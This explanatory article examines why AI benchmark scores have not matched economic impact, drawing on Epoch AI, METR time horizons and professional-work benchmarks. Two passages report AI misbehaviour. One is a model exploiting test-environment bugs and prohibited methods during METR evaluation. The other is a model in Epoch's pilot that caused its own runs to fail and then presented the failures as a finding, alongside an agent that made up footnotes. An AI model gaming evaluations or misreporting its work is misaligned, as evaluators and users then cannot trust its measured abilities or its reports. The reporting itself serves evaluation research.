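# Why AI benchmarks have not tracked economic impact: Epoch AI's 2025 argument and the responses to it

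## The essay and the puzzle it set out to explain

AI researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In 2025, developers often reported scores on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Its first problem is to find the sum of all number bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Because 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. Since b is greater than 9, it can only be 21 or 49, so the answer is 70. A program marks the problem right if the model's final number is 70 and wrong otherwise. The model's score is the share of problems it got right.

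Some benchmarks more closely resemble paid work. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real Python codebase and a description of a small defect to fix. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, analyzed this benchmark in 2025 and rated it among the best tests of AI coding. Epoch judged that a near-perfect score would strongly indicate that models can fix small to medium Python issues on their own, but the benchmark does not test most of a software engineer's job.

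A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, the best system scored 42.5 percent in early 2025, while people scored about 73 percent. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, a newsletter piece from that spring, defined near-saturation as a score above 85 percent and forecast that models would reach it by the end of the year.

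### The puzzle in early 2025

Scores were rising at that pace on many tests, but there was little sign of it in the economy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just reported that the best models had a 50 percent success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and that the length of task they could complete at that rate was doubling every seven months. Epoch AI asked why, if models could do an hour's work, billions of people were still writing their own emails, most of which take far less than an hour.

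According to Epoch AI, the combined revenues of leading AI companies grew more than ninefold over 2023 and 2024. But revenue measures what customers pay for AI, while the puzzle concerns how many tasks they automate and how much more they produce with it. A firm can buy subscriptions for its whole staff and produce about as much as before. By early 2025, benchmark scores and AI sales had both risen steeply, without a matching rise in automated work.

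### What Ho and Denain argued

Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain, both senior researchers at Epoch, wrote about the mismatch in a 2025 essay, *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*. It appeared in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch's weekly commentary newsletter, whose posts give their authors' views, not necessarily Epoch's.

Their explanation is historical, and a post on the forum LessWrong that links to the essay quotes part of it. In 2016, researchers working on autoregressive language models (programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word) tended not to think of AI as doing "economically useful tasks", because the systems of the day were too weak to do them. Researchers may therefore have deliberately built benchmarks as relatively cheap and simple stand-ins for real-world tasks. On this account, the benchmarks were a sensible choice for weak systems,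 but people kept using the scores after the systems had become strong.

The LessWrong linkpost says the "broad reason" for the disconnect is that AI progressed so fast that designers did not realize their benchmarks would soon be obsolete. Ho and Denain hedge this claim with "may" and introduce it as "another part of the story", adding it to an explanation they have already given, but the person who posted the link treats it as the whole explanation.

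That summary also shifts the claim, because obsolescence and cheapness are different faults. Until models master it, a test built from real client projects measures something clients pay for, while a collection of obscure riddles might stay difficult for a decade without ever measuring anything like that. Fast progress explains why benchmarks stop distinguishing between models, but the quoted passage is about why their tasks were so far from paid work in the first place.

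Most of the contrast between isolated, well-specified test tasks and long jobs that need context comes from the companion piece, though it is also a common summary of the essay. The companion piece describes the earlier essay as an account of why benchmarks have "historically" failed to reflect automation, then adds three reasons meant to apply now and in the future as well: measured abilities differ widely between domains, models are not reliable enough, and real tasks come bundled together and depend on context. The quoted passage from the essay mentions only that benchmark tasks were simple and cheap. The distinction matters for forecasting because better-designed tests could remove a problem that comes from what designers set out to do, but would only record one that comes from the nature of work.

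### Why tests stayed far from work

Even without a mistaken forecast, designers had reasons to avoid realistic work. A benchmark can rank models only if their scores differ. If someone had built a test from complete bookkeeping jobs in 2016, every model would have scored zero, and nobody could have told whether a new training method was an improvement. A test that every model passes has the same problem. Anyone who wants to compare models will therefore look for tasks that are hard but achievable, regardless of what those tasks are worth to an employer.

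The stated aims of well-known benchmarks fit this account, because they do not include measuring economic value. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. MMLU, from 2020, was meant to measure what models had learned from their training text across many subjects. GPQA was meant to provide questions for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI whose answers the supervisor cannot easily check. MMMU and MMLU-Pro were meant to track progress toward artificial general intelligence. Humanity's Last Exam consists of closed-ended questions on "cutting-edge" scientific knowledge.

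The same evidence counts against underestimated progress as the main cause. The GPQA questions had to be too hard for non-experts with full use of the internet, and the questions in Humanity's Last Exam had to be impossible to look up. People who write such questions expect strong models. They made their tests much harder than those of 2016, but hardly more like a job. The passage about cheap and simple proxies describes the older benchmarks well, but the newer ones need another explanation.

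Cost is part of the reason. Checking whether a model answered 70 takes a line of code, and the check works for every future model. Realistic tasks are expensive to write and often expensive to grade. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho estimates that GDPval, a set of job tasks built by OpenAI, took the work of hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars. Ho also tried getting AI to do his own job. According to Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*, his tasks included rebuilding an interactive web page for a complex economic model and turning a dataset into an article worth publishing. The article has no answer key, so a qualified person has to read each attempt, and do so again for each new model. A research group called CRUX has formed to run evaluations like this, which no program can grade, but the Epoch piece concedes that the field has been slow to move in this direction.

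Even people who want economically relevant benchmarks face practical limits. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how Epoch chooses tests for its public database. Epoch prioritizes benchmarks that capture economically valuable tasks, are not yet saturated and are already widely used. Those that Epoch runs itself must also be easy to run. A realistic test that is new and hard to run would do badly on the last two conditions.

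Career incentives have the same effect. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticism of AI evaluation, draws on work by Koch and Peterson, who argue that when high-status publication depends on record accuracy, the safest course for a scientist is to refine proven methods. Researchers can't claim a record on a messy test that two experts might grade differently, so a field that rewards records needs tests that quickly yield one clear number.

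### What developers chose to report

AI companies choose which benchmark results to publicize. Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks mentioned in 11 leading developers' announcements of 139 model releases during 2025. To keep the companies with the most releases from dominating the ranking, they scored each benchmark by the geometric mean of the number of developers that highlighted it and the number of releases in which it appeared.

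AIME 2025 appeared most often, in 46.8 percent of the announcements analyzed. GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA's science questions, came second, and LiveCodeBench, a coding test, came third. Baack and colleagues classify ten of the top fifteen benchmarks as testing mathematics at least in part. That count is somewhat high because it includes GPQA Diamond, whose questions they elsewhere divide among chemistry, physics and biology. Three of the fifteen test coding. SWE-bench Verified, in seventh place, is the closest on the list to paid work, and none of the benchmarks resembles accounting, sales or administration.

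Fortune (2025) had made the complaint that April from the perspective of companies buying AI. It noted that the announcements of OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek's R1 cited tests of graduate-level science and high-school mathematics, and it urged executives to build evaluations from their own data.

Beyond the few favorites, reporting was scattered. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 were each mentioned by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. Developers also labeled the same benchmark differently. Only 53.7 percent of the announcements that cited LiveCodeBench presented it as a test of coding, while others listed it under reasoning or agent abilities, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". This would have made it hard to track one work-related skill across companies over a year.

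The selection was changing, though, as mentions of mathematics, coding and general reasoning declined over 2025 and mentions of agentic tests, in which a model plans and uses tools over many steps, rose. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks in the collection were published in 2025, while the number of new mathematics benchmarks fell from 14 in 2024 to 8 in 2025. Companies were also writing more of the tests themselves. Industry employed 43.9 percent of benchmark authors across the whole collection, 49.3 percent for benchmarks published in 2025, and 64.5 percent for the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers highlighted.

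These findings describe only what developers advertised. Baack and colleagues left out the longer technical documents that accompany many releases, and developers surely run internal tests they never publish. The data also come from a single year, so they cannot show whether developers chose differently in 2025 than in 2020. They do show that someone who followed AI through launch announcements in 2025 mostly saw results from exam-style tests.

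### Whether a cheap proxy can still predict

Benchmark scores could still predict economic impact even if the history is right and designers built easy stand-ins with no thought of economic value. A proxy is as good as its correlation with the thing it stands for, whatever its maker intended. If the same improvements in training make a model better at contest mathematics and at drafting contracts, its mathematics score will give some indication of how well it drafts contracts. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, use this sort of reasoning for three newer tests drawn from professional work, among them GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They find the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can take over whole professions, but they still expect progress on them to correlate with real usefulness.

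A correlation between benchmark scores and economic value can show which of two models is more useful, but not how much more. A ten-point gain on AIME may reliably mark the more useful model without anyone knowing whether the gain is worth a billion dollars or nothing. Much of the surprise in early 2025 came from inferring the size of the economic impact from scores that nobody had calibrated to it. The historical argument holds up well on this narrower point, because people who were not trying to measure economic value had no reason to work out how much of it a point represented.

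A score that tracked general ability when a benchmark was new may also track it less well after developers have spent two years optimizing for it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being informative once people optimize for it. Developers know how the popular tests work and can train toward them, and in worse cases the test questions end up in the training data. Both are easier because most popular benchmarks are fixed and public. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, five code repositories supply more than 80 percent of the problems, and all of the code is public. This fills a gap in the argument from history, because the qualities that made these tests cheap also made them easy to train for.

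Almost any benchmark will correlate with almost any measure of AI's commercial success over time, because newer models score higher on nearly everything and also sell better. This correlation therefore cannot distinguish a benchmark that is still a good proxy from one that no longer is. Comparing models of the same age is more informative. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) corrects for release date, then applies factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which the same models tend to do well, to several hundred model configurations. The four benchmarks classed as economic group most strongly with tests of multi-step, tool-using work, while academic knowledge forms a separate factor. A model that is unusually good at exam questions for its date therefore need not be unusually good at work-like tasks, although factors of this type can still be correlated. According to the paper's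 subtitle, structural and predictive tests of validity disagree, so the grouping does not settle how well one kind of score predicts the other. The economic benchmarks are also themselves tests and do not directly measure what firms produce.

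## Why high test scores do not mean automated jobs

Epoch AI's companion piece, *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, gives three reasons why people still do many tasks that take an hour, or even ten minutes. The first is differences between domains, the second is reliability, and the third is bundled tasks and missing context. Epoch considers each reason strong enough to explain it on its own.

A rival explanation is that AI could already do these tasks but people had not noticed. Epoch accepts that this may explain some of the gap, but cites a 2025 survey by Lockey and colleagues in which 27 percent of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of those, 58 percent said AI tools were "not helpful, required or used for their work", 14 percent did not understand how to use them, and 12 percent did not trust them. Epoch calls this evidence weak. The most common answer does not distinguish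 workers whom AI cannot help from workers whose employers have not adopted it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Epoch's argument starts from the time horizon, which METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. METR then connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps,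 and runs it six times on each task. From the results, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which that predicted chance is 50 percent.

When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for an hour.

METR based its early-2025 trend on 13 models from 2019 to 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the one with the hour-long horizon. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

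METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

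### Why the latest figures are rough

METR can estimate a model's limit precisely only if the model fails some of the tasks. As Understanding AI explains, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the earlier set, so METR could not estimate its limit precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for that limit ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

In January 2026, METR tried to keep its task set ahead of improving AI models by enlarging it from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). But it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The Decoder counted only five tasks of 16 hours or more. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set.

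Cheating added to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used prohibited methods. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if these attempts counted as failures, which is METR's usual practice, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The November update has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are also estimates, so the "work week" is a rough figure.

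The growth rate of METR's time horizons is less uncertain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's.

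### An hour of software is not an hour of other work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Epoch notes that by some measures only about 35 percent of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software accounts for an even smaller share.

Epoch shows how much the choice of domain matters with an example from the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. If METR had used chess, a similar analysis would have given AI systems of the early 1990s a time horizon of hours or days, and modern ones a horizon of decades. Yet no chess program of the 1990s could do an hour of office work. Epoch acknowledges that the conversion from chess ratings to human time is speculative. But chess would not have been an absurd choice, because some researchers once considered it highly relevant to general intelligence.

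The comparison is somewhat unfair to current AI, because a language model that fixes code can also draft a letter, while a chess program could only play chess. Skill at one task is better evidence of skill at another when the same general system does both.

Epoch's computer-use example avoids this problem. On OSWorld, people took a median of about 112 seconds per task, and the best AI system in early 2025 completed fewer than half the tasks. Its 50 percent horizon on this kind of work was therefore probably under two minutes, while the best model on METR's tasks had reached an hour. Epoch did not expect this gap to last past 2025. Horizons could also be longer than an hour on other work, since models could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

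Performance can be just as uneven within one line of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. An average time horizon for "AI research" would hide that difference. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

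### What higher reliability does to the horizon

A model that succeeds half the time is of limited use to someone who wants to delegate a task without checking the result. METR made this point when it introduced its time-horizon measure, noting that the best models could do some tasks that take experts hours, but could reliably do only those that take up to a few minutes.

Epoch puts numbers on the problem. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 1 at a 50 percent success rate and 4 at 80 percent. In METR's early-2025 results, the best model's horizon fell from about an hour at 50 percent to about 15 minutes at 80 percent. A fourfold increase in the odds went with a fourfold fall in the horizon. If that relationship holds at every success rate *p*, the horizon *h* is:

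h(p) = h(50%) × (1 − p)/p

The table applies the formula to a one-hour horizon, as in early 2025, and to a 40-hour work week.

| Required success rate | Odds of success | Horizon, starting from 60 minutes | Horizon, starting from 40 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 | 60 minutes | 40 hours |
| 80% | 4 | 15 minutes | 10 hours |
| 95% | 19 | about 3 minutes | about 2 hours |
| 99% | 99 | about 36 seconds | about 24 minutes |

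The bottom rows are extrapolations. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred had a faulty scoring program, even a perfect model would score only 99 percent.

Results for a later model also show how fragile the extrapolation is. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. The formula's prediction at 80 percent is fairly close, at 34 minutes. At 99 percent it predicts 83 seconds, but a logistic curve through both of METR's figures gives about 29 seconds.

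The curve may also have the wrong shape. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Within that range, a slightly stricter success requirement could cut the horizon from half an hour to a couple of minutes. The formula's drop from 15 minutes to 3 is within the same range.

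How much this matters depends on the success rate a job requires. Epoch suggests that real tasks often need 95 percent or more, citing self-driving cars as the classic case, but says the right figure is unclear in general. It concludes that the need for reliability shortens the one-hour horizon more than tenfold. By the formula, the horizon shrinks that much only if the job requires a success rate above about 91 percent. A much less reliable model may still save time if someone checks its output and can do so quickly.

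Failures are also uneven across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could hand over the first group with some confidence, but finding out which tasks belong to it may take a lot of trial and error.

### Whether people would do any better

Like models, people fail more often at longer tasks. METR's human testers succeeded on almost all of the four-second tasks but only about half of the hour-long ones. A model with a one-hour horizon also succeeds on about half of hour-long tasks, so by that standard it was already doing as well as the testers.

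Epoch replies that many of the human failures had causes that do not apply to AI. Some testers lacked the right expertise, and others gave up because of interruptions or boredom. The pay scheme probably contributed, because testers, unlike most employees, could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or abandoning a hard task for another.

This is a good reason not to treat the testers' 50 percent as the normal human success rate, but it does not establish what a motivated expert would achieve. If motivated experts succeed 80 percent of the time at some kind of work, then 80 percent is the fair standard for AI, and the horizon shrinks fourfold instead of a hundredfold. METR's task lengths also exclude the time people spent on failed attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for those attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which is small compared with the effect of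 requiring a higher success rate.

### Why people still write their own emails

Epoch's third reason is easiest to see in email. Models could already write a plausible message faster than any person, so the piece's author went through some emails from the previous year to see what had stopped AI from handling them.

One message was about a possible job and a call to discuss it. A model would have had no information about whether the author was interested or when the author was free. Another message followed up on a conversation about a project, and the model had no record of that conversation. People interested in Epoch's line of research wrote to ask for advice, but a model would have had little information about what the work is like or how Epoch operates internally. Someone else wanted feedback on a piece of work, but AI lacked expertise in the topic. A more capable model could solve that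 last problem, unlike the others, without more information about the recipient.

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, but someone who knows the project might need much less time. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

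Splitting a job into small pieces does not remove the difficulty, because each piece depends on context from the others, and when the result is wrong it is hard to tell which piece was at fault. For these reasons, Epoch considers it absurd to argue that an AI able to do every one-second task could do everything, even though any job consists of such moments. Errors also compound. A model that gets each step of a 20-step job right 95 percent of the time will complete the whole job correctly only 36 percent of the time, assuming its errors are independent and it never catches them.

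### What memory, tools and company files can change

Giving a model more information most directly weakens the argument that it lacks context. A model that can read a calendar can propose a time for a call, and one with the project's files and past messages can write many of the follow-ups. Conversations are harder to provide because, as Epoch points out, someone would have to record them routinely, which raises privacy and security problems and would require social norms to change. A model also cannot learn from records whether the recipient wants the job if the recipient has not decided.

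Memory and tools should also improve reliability, because some errors come from missing information and tools let an agent test its work before handing it over. The reliability problem may shrink at a predictable rate even without them. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend to horizons at 50 and 80 percent. If so, closing the 99-fold gap in the table would take between six and seven doublings, which is nearly four years at the 2025 rate or about two at the rate Faisal reports.

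Differences between domains may last longer, because giving a model access to files does not teach it a skill. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This method is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

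AI companies can give agents access to the companies' own code and data, so their internal work partly tests how much such access helps. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from Google to estimate agents' time horizons on this work. Faisal gives the results, at an 80 percent success rate, as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

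Naam, an author and investor, derived the benchmark-based figures from the models' scores on an Epoch index that combines many tests, not from direct measurements by METR. Some of the internal requests may also have been impossible for anyone to complete, an objection Naam addresses. But the required success rate cannot explain the gap, because both sets of figures use the same one, and the internal work was AI research, which is close to METR's domain. The messiness of real tasks probably explains much of the gap, even at companies with strong reasons to give their agents the context they need.

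## Whether tests built from paid work close the gap

In February 2026, Anson Ho, co-author of the historical essay, argued in a piece for Epoch AI that tests built from paid work also largely failed to track economic impact. They should have done better than earlier benchmarks if the problem was the use of exam questions. Ho singled out GDPval, OpenAI's set of job tasks, as the most likely early indicator of job automation. Models had matched industry experts on it shortly after its release, but AI's economic impact remained muted.

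Ho argues that researchers rely on clean, closed tasks because they want to test each new model quickly and automatically. He compares this to searching under a streetlight because the light is better there. If he is right, replacing exam questions with job tasks will close only part of the gap.

### Three tests of professional work

Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks that month. For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client, using a price list and World Health Organization standards found on the web. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. The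 win-or-tie rate is the share of tasks on which the AI's work wins or ties.

The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already done for clients on the platform Upwork. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, or about $600 each. For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of the earbuds' features. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

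APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one, a lawyer must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data as EU privacy law defines it. The files provided include documents about another client and about privacy laws outside the EU. An AI model grades the answer against a list of facts.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
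|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them | Past freelance projects | Experts wrote them, then made them harder for AI |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | Experts compare AI and human work | AI model checks a list of facts |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

Models did much better on GDPval than on the shorter APEX-Agents tasks, so scores do not simply fall as the work gets longer. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that judges can assess by looking or listening, so it leans toward multimedia, where models are generally weaker than with text. The 4 percent result therefore does not show that real projects are harder than invented ones.

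The percentages also need different yardsticks. Suppose two equally good professionals did every GDPval task and the judges called a tie on a share *t* of them. Each professional would win half of the rest, giving both a win-or-tie rate of:

t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

GPT-5.2 Pro, the leader in February, won 60 percent of its comparisons and tied 14 percent, for a combined 74 percent. With the same share of ties, a model equal to the human experts would win or tie 57 percent, so GPT-5.2 Pro was well above parity. By the same reasoning, parity on the Remote Labor Index is at least 50 percent but not necessarily 100, because a second freelancer would also lose some comparisons with the first. All this assumes that judges assess the work as a paying customer would. Brand and Burnham found little about how the benchmarks' developers keep judges from relying on superficial qualities.

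### What the tasks leave out

A likely reason GDPval's tasks are so clean is that a fair comparison requires giving every model the same materials, which must then contain everything the model needs. Automatic scoring cannot be the reason, because human experts grade the results.

All three benchmarks give the model a single prompt and grade its output. A human worker would normally ask what the client wanted, show a draft and respond to comments. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply exactly the information needed. Brand and Burnham consider this more realistic for freelancers, who usually know little about a client's business, than for office workers. None of the benchmarks requires a model to consider a company's wider policies or strategy, and removing confidential details may have simplified the data.

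APEX-Agents combines automatic scoring with a somewhat messy workspace, to which duplicate files and half-finished work from unrelated projects were added. But about 90 percent of its tasks call for a text answer, which another model can check for particular facts. Automatic scoring therefore seems to limit how open-ended the result can be more than how messy the workspace can be.

Brand and Burnham expect that if models reached near-perfect scores, workers would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do.

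Designers of newer tests still have to choose which work to include. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes a benchmark of 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, all with verifiable outcomes. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, at 45.9 percent. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that this test and GDPval wrongly choose fields by their share of GDP or from a standard list of occupations. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for comparing the best models, but using GDPx to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy would leave out much of the work on which that effect depends.

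### When a test makes AI look weaker than it is

Missing context inflates scores, but a poor scaffold lowers them. In the first Remote Labor Index evaluations, models had one hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average, and their computers had little of the relevant software. Some models used a Linux desktop that could not run Photoshop. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents also understates what models can do. It gives them 79 special tools, many of which merely repackage common Python software that the models could probably use better directly.

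The Remote Labor Index team has since tested models with a much more generous setup, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Models ran in standard coding agents, with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent critiqued each piece of work, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. The best automation rate had risen from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 4.2 percent with Claude Opus 4.6. With the new setup, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent.

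That July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a score of 16.1 percent for Fable 5. US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, according to the Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026). The later score of 15.8 percent probably covers the full set, since it corresponds to 38 successes in 240 projects, whereas 16.1 percent corresponds to 35 in 218.

The sixfold rise since October reflects both better models and a better setup. Rerunning the October models with the new scaffold would separate the two effects. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 gives a cleaner measure of progress because both used the same scaffold. However, the Center for AI Safety raised the budget from $50 per project for Opus 4.8 to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

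If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while clients paid freelancers an average of $600. Actual spending may have been lower, but the client would also have to pay someone to find the acceptable results.

The index's results are also a reason to be cautious about applying time horizons to other work. Models were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. They needed only minutes for some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a professional can sometimes do quickly.

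### Whether AI can grade open-ended work

The Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI judge could replace its expensive human graders. The judge opened the AI's and the freelancer's files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness to match the human verdicts on four earlier models, whose combined automation rate was 3.3 percent. They then used the judge on two newer models.

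| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. But it exaggerated the models' progress, scoring Opus 4.8 as about six times as successful as the earlier models, while the human judges found it only two and a half times as successful.

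Grading these projects takes some of the same skills as doing them. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge would have to open the 3D model in the right software to notice. This supports Ho's concern about automatic evaluation, at least for measuring how much work AI can do. The AI judge may still be good enough for choosing between two AI models.

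### Epoch tries to automate its own work

As an alternative, Ho tried to get AI to do his own job and judged the results by whether he would use them. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks and forecast when AI would succeed.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model | Page worked, but with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
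| Write an article from survey data | Readable, but Ho would rather have started again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to Substack and Epoch's website | Agent copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

For the article, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments over two rounds. The model added the missing graphs and links, but the article still had inaccuracies and stilted writing. The publishing task, which Ho finds tedious but easy, went worst. At one point the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

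Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Six models were tested. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

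*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart.

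In one way, the models faced a stricter standard than people do. They had to succeed on their first attempt, while Ho usually gets comments from colleagues before finishing an article. The average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues dropped because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

The next generation of models also fell short. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again tested six models on Epoch's work. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that led Epoch's index of overall AI capability.

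No reported result has yet surpassed Ho's forecasts for the three tasks, but AI has improved faster than he assumed in making them. He expected its time horizon at 50 percent success to reach about a day by the end of 2026, and it had reached roughly a work week by November. He guessed that a person would need several days to rebuild the web page, so success at that task should now seem more likely than the 10 percent he gave it. AI has also quickly become better at using computers. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty, using the game's on-screen controls.

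Epoch's later trials are only indirect evidence about the forecasts. They included interactive tools and short research reports, but the October trial allowed no comments, whereas Ho allowed two rounds on his article.

### How much of the gap was design

The top score on the Remote Labor Index in February 2026 was 4 percent, so anyone following it had little reason to wonder why AI was not replacing freelancers. The choice of tasks can therefore explain much, but not all, of the earlier surprise that high benchmark scores had not brought more economic impact. GDPval's tasks came from experts in 44 occupations, and models still did far better on them than their economic impact would suggest.

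The contrast with Epoch's trials suggests that results depend on how much context a test supplies and how it defines success. On GDPval, experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to a professional's most of the time. Much newer models failed every task in Epoch's October trial, where they had to find relevant information for themselves and produce something Epoch would use. The tasks differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but test designers could include both requirements. Doing so costs more and makes results harder to compare across organizations.

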